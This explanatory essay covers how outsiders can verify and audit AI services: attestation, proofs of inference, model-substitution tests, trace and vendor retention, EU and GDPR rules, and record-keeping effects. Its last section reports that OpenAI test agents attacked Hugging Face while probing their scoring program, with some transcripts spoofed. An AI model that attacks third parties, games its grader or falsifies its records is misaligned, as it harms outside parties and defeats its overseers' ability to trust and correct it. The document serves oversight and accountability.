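An outsider checking a large AI system can start with the files. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file, so she can compile the published code and compare the file's hash with that of the shop's copy. Published weights need no compiling, so she can compare their hashes directly. If everything matches, she knows that the shop has the right files, but not that its server used them on day 20.

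Attestation is meant to show that a server is running the published software. It uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that shields programs and data from outside interference. The hardware computes hashes of the software it loads and signs them with a key that the server's operator can't extract. A customer can check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the published files.

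In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model running on an NVIDIA H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the server produced 943 tokens per second with protection and 971 without it, a drop of about 3%. With a single request, the drop was about 15%.

Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation the most robust defence against a provider that secretly changes the software or the model. But it only works if providers offer it and customers trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. A signed hash is meaningless unless people know which file it belongs to, so the serving software should be open source and customers need a way to check the hash of the weights. Published code can therefore also be used with an attestation from a run to show which program handled that run.

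### Proofs of inference

A provider could also attach to each answer a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it, but making these proofs can take a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to make a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check it. In the paper's own protocol, the provider takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values of the computation, and then reveals only those along one path through the network. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and no longer rests on cryptographic assumptions alone. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that another commitment scheme adds less than 1% to the provider's time on LLaMA2. The schemes don't all give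 the same guarantee, so comparing their speeds can mislead.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also checks only part of the computation. The provider commits to the whole computation before it learns which chunks it must prove. Otherwise it could compute those chunks correctly and fake the rest. Sampling saves work but can miss a fake. If a provider faked one chunk out of 20 and had to prove five chosen at random, it would be caught only a quarter of the time. The method always checks the chunks next to the input and the output to reduce this risk there.

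A proof could be valid even if the model it covers is much worse than the advertised one. The paper's method converts the model's numbers into whole numbers, and an early conversion was so coarse that the model produced nonsense. A proof that this computation was carried out correctly could still be valid.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to avoid the conversion by committing to the floating-point arithmetic that the provider's server performs. It is intended for closed models, so the proof must hide the weights and the number of layers. The proof would show that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which processor carried it out. The paper argues that creating such a record afterwards would cost the provider at least as much as honest service.

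### Testing for a substituted model

If a vendor offers neither attestation nor proofs, the shop can still send prompts and compare the answers with those of the model it pays for. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of doing this against a provider that tries to avoid detection. Such a provider could, for example, serve a quantised model, whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory and computation.

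| Test | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| A classifier that recognises a model's writing style | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, at distinguishing a model from its quantised version |
| Asking the model what it is | It usually names its family, but rarely its size or precision, and a hidden instruction can make it give a false name |
| Comparing many answers statistically | Little better than chance when the provider swaps the model for 20% of requests |
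| Benchmark scores | Often too close: one model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantised version 77.8% |
| Comparing exact answers without random sampling | The providers' answers never fully matched those of a local copy |
| Comparing the probabilities of tokens | The strongest of these tests, but few providers reveal enough, and the tester needs her own copy of the model |

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

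Substitution is probably common at least among "shadow APIs", services that resell access to commercial models without documenting where they get it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in 187 academic papers and checked 24 models sold by three of them. Eleven of the models failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that their results don't cover the other 14 services.

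Newer tests are much better than those of 2025. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 model substitutions that would have made economic sense for a provider, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check for model substitution with five simple questions, such as asking the model to pick a number from a list, because models have different favourites. They ask each question 50 times and combine the results. Suppose the real model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 trials, while the model being checked picks it in 15 of 50. A standard statistical test puts the chance of so large a difference between identical models below 1 in 10,000. In tests with 16 models, the method clearly separated honest service from substitution. For the four models Miao and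 colleagues priced, the decision was right more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, plus a one-time cost of up to 96 cents to collect the reference answers.

A provider that swaps the model for only a few requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents a method for this case, which requires the tester to have the real model's weights. The tester calculates how surprising each answer would be if the real model had written it. An honest provider's settings, such as the temperature, tend to make all the answers more surprising or all less so, whereas a substitute's answers stand out individually. The tester corrects for the common shift and counts the answers that still stand out.

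API-TAIL used 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, and a few minutes of computing. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same variety of honest settings, never detected it in the settings where the company compared them. API-TAIL's false alarm rate was below 7% for each of 26 honest services. But in one setting, it never detected a 10% substitution by an earlier release of the same model.

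A vendor can fail a test like this without committing fraud. When Miao and colleagues kept the real model but changed its instructions or settings, their test often rejected it. It rejected GPT-6 Sol every time after a large change, such as telling the model to prefer the last option. With a 5% false alarm rate, a shop that tested an honest vendor every week would also have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

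These tests also use a batch of answers collected for testing, so the customer can't use them to find out which model handled her request on day 20.

### A genuine record of a wrong decision

Suppose the refund shop passes every check. Its program matches the published code, the model is the one it pays for, and nobody has altered the log. The shop still refuses the customer a refund, because the lookup returned last year's policy. All the evidence is genuine, and it proves that the shop ran its stated procedure on the wrong document.

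The procedure itself may also be unfair. A shop could commit to a rule that refuses every customer from a poor district, apply it consistently for a year and prove that it did so. A proof of inference can show that certain weights turned a prompt into "REFUSE", but it doesn't explain why they did.

A log contains only the events that a programmer set it up to record. The trace of the day-20 run has no entry for a human action, but this is evidence that no employee intervened only if the software records every intervention. If an employee could change a decision directly in the shop's database without the change being logged, the trace would have no entry for it and the hash chain would still be intact.

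## Who may see what, and how long it is kept

A genuine log doesn't help the customer if the shop has deleted it or won't let her read it. Who should see material and how long to keep it depend on what people want it for.

| | Purpose | Material needed | Usual viewer | How long it must exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-sourcing | Letting others use, study, change and share the system | Code, weights, information about the training data | Anyone | As long as people use the system or want to study it |
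| Inspection | Finding out what happened in one run | The trace of that run | The operator's engineers, and the affected person if the operator or a court allows it | Until the time for complaints has passed |
| Explanation | Finding out why the model produced an output | The exact prompt and the same version of the model, ideally with its internals | Researchers; the affected person usually gets a short account | As long as someone may dispute the output |
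| Audit | Establishing whether the system meets a standard | A fair sample of records from the whole period, documentation, access for tests | The auditor, and sometimes a regulator | The whole audited period, plus the time the audit takes |

Researchers who want to explain an output need the model as well as the record. If the vendor withdraws the model after six months, they can still read the stored prompt, but nobody can rerun it with one number changed.

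### A yearly audit with one month of evidence

Suppose the shop deletes each trace after 30 days. That suits its engineer, who usually hears about a fault within days and needs only a few traces to find it. The short limit is also cheap, and a thief who breaks in gets one month of customers' messages instead of several years' worth.

The auditor comes once a year. Of the 50,000 decisions the assistant has made since her last visit, only the 4,100 or so from the last month still have a trace. If she samples 300 of these and finds no wrongful refusals, she can report an upper bound of about 1% on their rate for that month. For the whole year, she has to assume that every decision without a trace was a wrongful refusal, which raises the bound to about 92%.

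The customer on day 20 wrote on 21 September. Suppose the engineer removed last year's policy file a week later and the auditor arrived in January. The traces of the wrongful refusals would have expired in October, so the auditor would find only a month of correct decisions and could honestly report them.

Keeping every trace for 13 months would solve this, but the shop would have to store 50,000 people's messages, some of which mention an illness or a debt. One alternative is for its program to pick each decision for long storage with a probability of 1 in 167, which would leave the auditor about 300 traces spread over the year. The program has to pick at random and at the time of the decision, before anyone at the shop knows which decisions will look bad.

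The shop could also keep a short record of every decision, with the purchase date, the request date, the outcome and the policy version the lookup returned. With these records and an archive of old policies, an auditor can count wrongful refusals without reading what anybody wrote. She couldn't use them to find a fault in the prompt's wording, so the shop would still want to keep some full traces.

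### What one tracing tool keeps

LangSmith is LangChain's commercial service for storing traces. According to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* (March 2026), a new trace normally lasts 14 days, after which not even the company's support staff can restore it. If a shop kept this default setting and a customer complained three weeks after being refused, the shop could no longer retrieve the trace of her case.

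For a higher price, customers can move traces to an extended tier, which in March 2026 kept them for 400 days. On 14 September 2026, LangChain cut the maximum for its cloud customers to 180 days for new traces. These customers can still keep inputs and outputs for longer by copying them into a "dataset", which LangSmith keeps indefinitely. Companies that run LangSmith on their own servers choose their own periods.

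By default, a trace moves to the extended tier automatically if it matches a new automation rule or if a new evaluator, a program that grades runs, scores it. LangChain reasons that these traces are more interesting than the rest. That is sensible for an engineer looking for faults, but it could badly mislead an auditor. If the shop's rule picks out runs that led to complaints, then after a few weeks nearly all the remaining traces will come from those runs, and a random sample of them will greatly exaggerate the rate of wrongful refusals.

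Deletion isn't quite complete either. LangChain deletes the inputs and outputs but may keep some metadata about each trace indefinitely, for analytics and billing.

Langfuse, a competing tool, has the opposite default. According to its *Data Retention*, it deletes nothing automatically unless the customer sets a retention period, which must be at least three days. On its cloud service, customers can view data from the last 30 days, 90 days or three years, depending on their plan. This limit restricts viewing but does not delete anything. A shop on the smallest plan could lose sight of a trace after 30 days, even though the trace still exists and could leak.

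### What the model vendors keep

If the shop rents its model, the vendor receives every prompt and may keep a copy for its own purposes. The retention periods below apply to the programming interfaces (APIs) that businesses use to call the models. The two companies described these periods in November and December 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's *API and data retention* |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Prompts and outputs not retained, except 30 days for certain powerful models |
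| Features that store more | Responses for at least 30 days in one common interface; conversations until the customer deletes them | Batches of requests for 29 days; files until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Zero data retention | For customers OpenAI approves, on eligible features | By arrangement with the sales team, on eligible features |
| What may remain anyway | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Conversations flagged by safety systems, for up to 2 years; data the law requires |

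The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, while the newer document says that by default it does not retain them at all. The practice may have changed in between, or the two documents may use "retain" differently. The June version also gives a period of up to seven years for the scores that safety classifiers assign to flagged conversations.

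A zero data retention agreement applies only to the vendor's copy of the data. The shop can still store a full trace of every call on its own machines, which keeps the system inspectable. It probably should do so, since the vendor keeps its logs to detect misuse, not to help the shop's customers with their complaints.

Vendors have their own reasons to keep more data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for which the company requires data to be kept for at least 30 days, because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that business customers objected that this made it hard to use the company's most capable models with sensitive information.

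OpenAI agrees about the risk, and *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that an agent may also go wrong gradually over a long task, for example by continuing after someone has told it to stop. To address this, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps the content on storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search the content for suspicious patterns. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it. Anthropic is introducing a similar option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases, and in the meantime lets eligible customers use zero retention with its Fable models.

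Under these arrangements, a record can exist for months without the vendor being able to read it. That protects a hospital's patients, but anyone investigating misuse has to ask the customer for the evidence, and the customer may be the one responsible. OpenAI, however, can stop offering a particular customer zero retention on a model, after written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what its classifiers flag.

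### The reasoning text that customers don't get

A shop that records everything the vendor returns may still miss much of what the model wrote. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it would show users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. It cited user experience, its competitive position and its wish to monitor the unedited text for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic also began returning summaries in place of the full reasoning with Claude 4, in May 2025. DeepSeek showed the whole chain of thought of its R1 model, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its output.

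The commercial reason for withholding the full chain of thought is plausible, since a competitor could train its own model on it. The monitoring reason also has some merit, because a company that published every chain of thought would be under pressure to train its models to write presentable ones. But the shop's trace then contains a summary of a chain of thought that may itself misrepresent what the model did. Neither an engineer nor an auditor working from the shop's records can check the summary against the original. Only the vendor, or someone with the vendor's permission, can do that.

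### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The refund assistant almost certainly isn't high-risk, but a similar assistant that the shop used to judge which customers could be trusted to pay in instalments probably would be. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

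| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation available to regulators until 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
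| 74 | Provider | Give regulators the documentation and training data they need, and the source code under two conditions |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain to an affected person the role of the system in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

Article 12 requires logs to cover events that help people spot risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its use. It lists particular contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use and the input that led to a match. The article does not mention prompts or fetched documents, so a provider could arguably comply with logs that record that a lookup took place but not which text it returned.

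Six months is also a short time for an audit. If a deployer kept logs for only the minimum period, a yearly auditor could sample only half the year. LangSmith's new maximum for cloud customers is slightly shorter than six calendar months, which last between 181 and 184 days. The ten-year rule covers records of how the provider designed and tested the system. A regulator could still read these eight years after launch, although every log of what the system did to particular people in its first years might be gone.

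Under Article 74, regulators can see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have failed to settle the matter. Leaving source code until last fits the finding that it reveals little about a learned model. Article 74 doesn't mention the weights, which contain the learned rule, but Annex VII gives the bodies that certify some systems access to the trained model and its parameters, also as a last resort.

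Article 86 covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree, and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even when an employee makes the final decision based on the system's output.

Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for systems that are safety components of regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Those duties include the rules on logs and documentation. Articles 74 and 86 are in a different chapter of the Act, so it is less clear whether their dates moved, but they will have little effect until systems must meet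 the high-risk requirements.

### Researchers and outside auditors

Europe's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to see records that neither the public nor customers can get. Article 40 applies to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding, can protect the data and will publish her results free of charge. The regulator then sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.

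The researcher may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as effects on elections or public health, or to study how well the platform deals with those risks. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request. Someone studying whether X's ranking harms public debate could try this route to obtain the ranking's undisclosed values, but a user who only wants to know why her reply ranked low could not.

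Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit early that year that looked back twelve months would need records from 2027, so a developer that deletes its records after 30 days would have to start keeping them longer well before the first audit.

### Why an algorithm is not an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025).

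A woman called CK in the judgment had asked for a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. Yet the information it sent her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good.

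In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained itself. CK tried to enforce the decision, but the city of Vienna held that the agency had already done enough. The next court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

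The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because a person can't be expected to understand the decision from either. The company must provide an intelligible explanation even if its system is complex. Telling her how much the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough.

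This answer follows from the purpose of the right, which is to help a person understand why a company refused her so that she can dispute the decision, as the regulation allows. For CK, a sentence such as "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years" (an invented example) would be more useful than a page of algebra. The word "actually" means that the explanation also has to be faithful.

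Suppose the refund shop gave its customer this kind of explanation: "You would have received a refund if you had asked within 14 days." She knows the policy allows 30, so she would see the fault. It's debatable whether the GDPR entitles her to that explanation, since the right covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal effects or affect a person to a similar degree. A refusal to return money the shop owes her may qualify, but a court could find a cheap purchase too trivial.

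Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets and other people's data deserve protection, but it would not let the company decide alone what to withhold. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

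So a judge may read the formula, while CK reads a plain account of it and the public sees neither. CK has a separate right to check that the data about her are correct, but she can't verify the account of the formula herself. If she suspects it is false, she may have to rely on an official to compare it with the formula.

### Limits on storage, and an order not to delete

The GDPR also allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and to collect only the data that purpose needs. The regulation sets no number of days. The shop could justify 30 days for repairing faults, and probably 13 months for a yearly audit if it had planned one. It could not justify keeping records just because they might be useful someday.

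The same regulation requires organisations to keep records of how they process personal data, so that regulators can check on them. A company can meet both duties if it separates records about its process from records about people. A note recording when someone added the 30-day policy to the folder contains no customer's data, so the shop can keep it for years.

A court can also prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in that case ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The publishers wanted the logs as evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

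The order did not cover business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs to preserve for them. In October the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. The magistrate judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

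The publishers had a fair reason to want the conversations preserved, since once an operator erases a system's output, nobody can prove what the system wrote. But most of the people whose conversations OpenAI preserved had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and many had deliberately deleted them. A retention period is only the time after which a company intends to delete something. If customers need to be sure that nobody will ever read a message, it is safer for the company not to store it.

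### What record-keeping does to an organisation

Keeping records requires storage and raises privacy concerns. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines a less obvious problem, which is that people reorganise their work around the records. The idea comes from Philip Agre, who argued in the 1990s that a computer can track an activity only after someone has broken it into units the computer can represent and persuaded people to work in those units. "Accountability capture" is the same process when the records are kept for oversight.

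Their main example is software that monitors office attendance. An employer logs each time an employee's card opens the door, and documents the rule it uses to issue warnings. Employees who learn the rule may tap in, have a coffee and go home. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. To enforce such a rule, an employer may also have to record when people leave. It then has more data about its staff but may not know any better who is working.

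*Accountability Capture* surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% worked for organisations that automatically recorded information about their systems, and 47% for organisations that kept some records by hand. At least 19% of the organisations had added record-keeping to a system already in use. The shop would be doing the same if it waited for the first complaint before it started keeping records.

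Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. Some mentioned better compliance or efficiency. Twenty-two had seen employees change their behaviour, for instance by becoming more careful with customers' details. But 23 had seen employees try to resist or evade the records, and one described colleagues who "became less active with their work". Sixteen worked for organisations that had to record information they would have preferred not to record.

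These numbers give reason to expect side effects, but they don't measure how common those effects are. The respondents came from an online recruitment service, most had five years' experience or less, and each reported only a personal impression of one organisation. Nobody checked whether the records became more accurate or whether anyone used them to correct a problem.

Knowing how people might evade record-keeping is more useful to the shop than the percentages. People may adjust the timing or contents of a record, classify events in a flattering way, or avoid the activity that triggers it. If the shop starts logging every edit to its policy folder with the employee's name, staff may take more care when removing old files, but they may also put off necessary edits or share one login. If the log shows fewer edits, an auditor can't tell from it which of these happened.

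### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for developers. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises.

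The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026). METR and Redwood published the report on 26 August. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' transcripts after 30 days, the earliest would have been gone a month before publication.

The investigators established the scale of the incident by reading transcripts of the agents' runs, including chains of thought of the kind that OpenAI withholds from customers. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company blog, reports that there were about 1,200 agents, that 700 of them took part in the attack, and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Anyone who trusted every transcript would have misunderstood part of what happened, even though the records came directly from the company that ran the agents.

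The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored their test worked. They inferred this from what the agents wrote and did, because logs don't record motives. The reasons a model writes down may not be what drove its behavior.

A thread reposted by The Code, apparently by one of the investigators, makes fairly modest claims about the result. The writer thinks the team mapped the overall story and reached a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, including whether they knew that their actions were unwanted. An aggregate understanding of hundreds of agents doesn't establish why any one of them joined in. The team also used AI models in the investigation. The writer had no strong reason to believe that those models would try to undermine it, which is weaker evidence than having checked that they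 didn't.

OpenAI could redact the report before publication. The investigators state that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Outsiders can't verify this, but a statement from people who saw the originals is better evidence than one from OpenAI alone would be.

METR regards the work as a first step. According to The Decoder, METR wants a full investigation into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned countermeasures would address the cause. To answer the first question, investigators would need records of how OpenAI trained the models, not just transcripts of the incident. METR acknowledges that an inquiry of that scope could take weeks or months.
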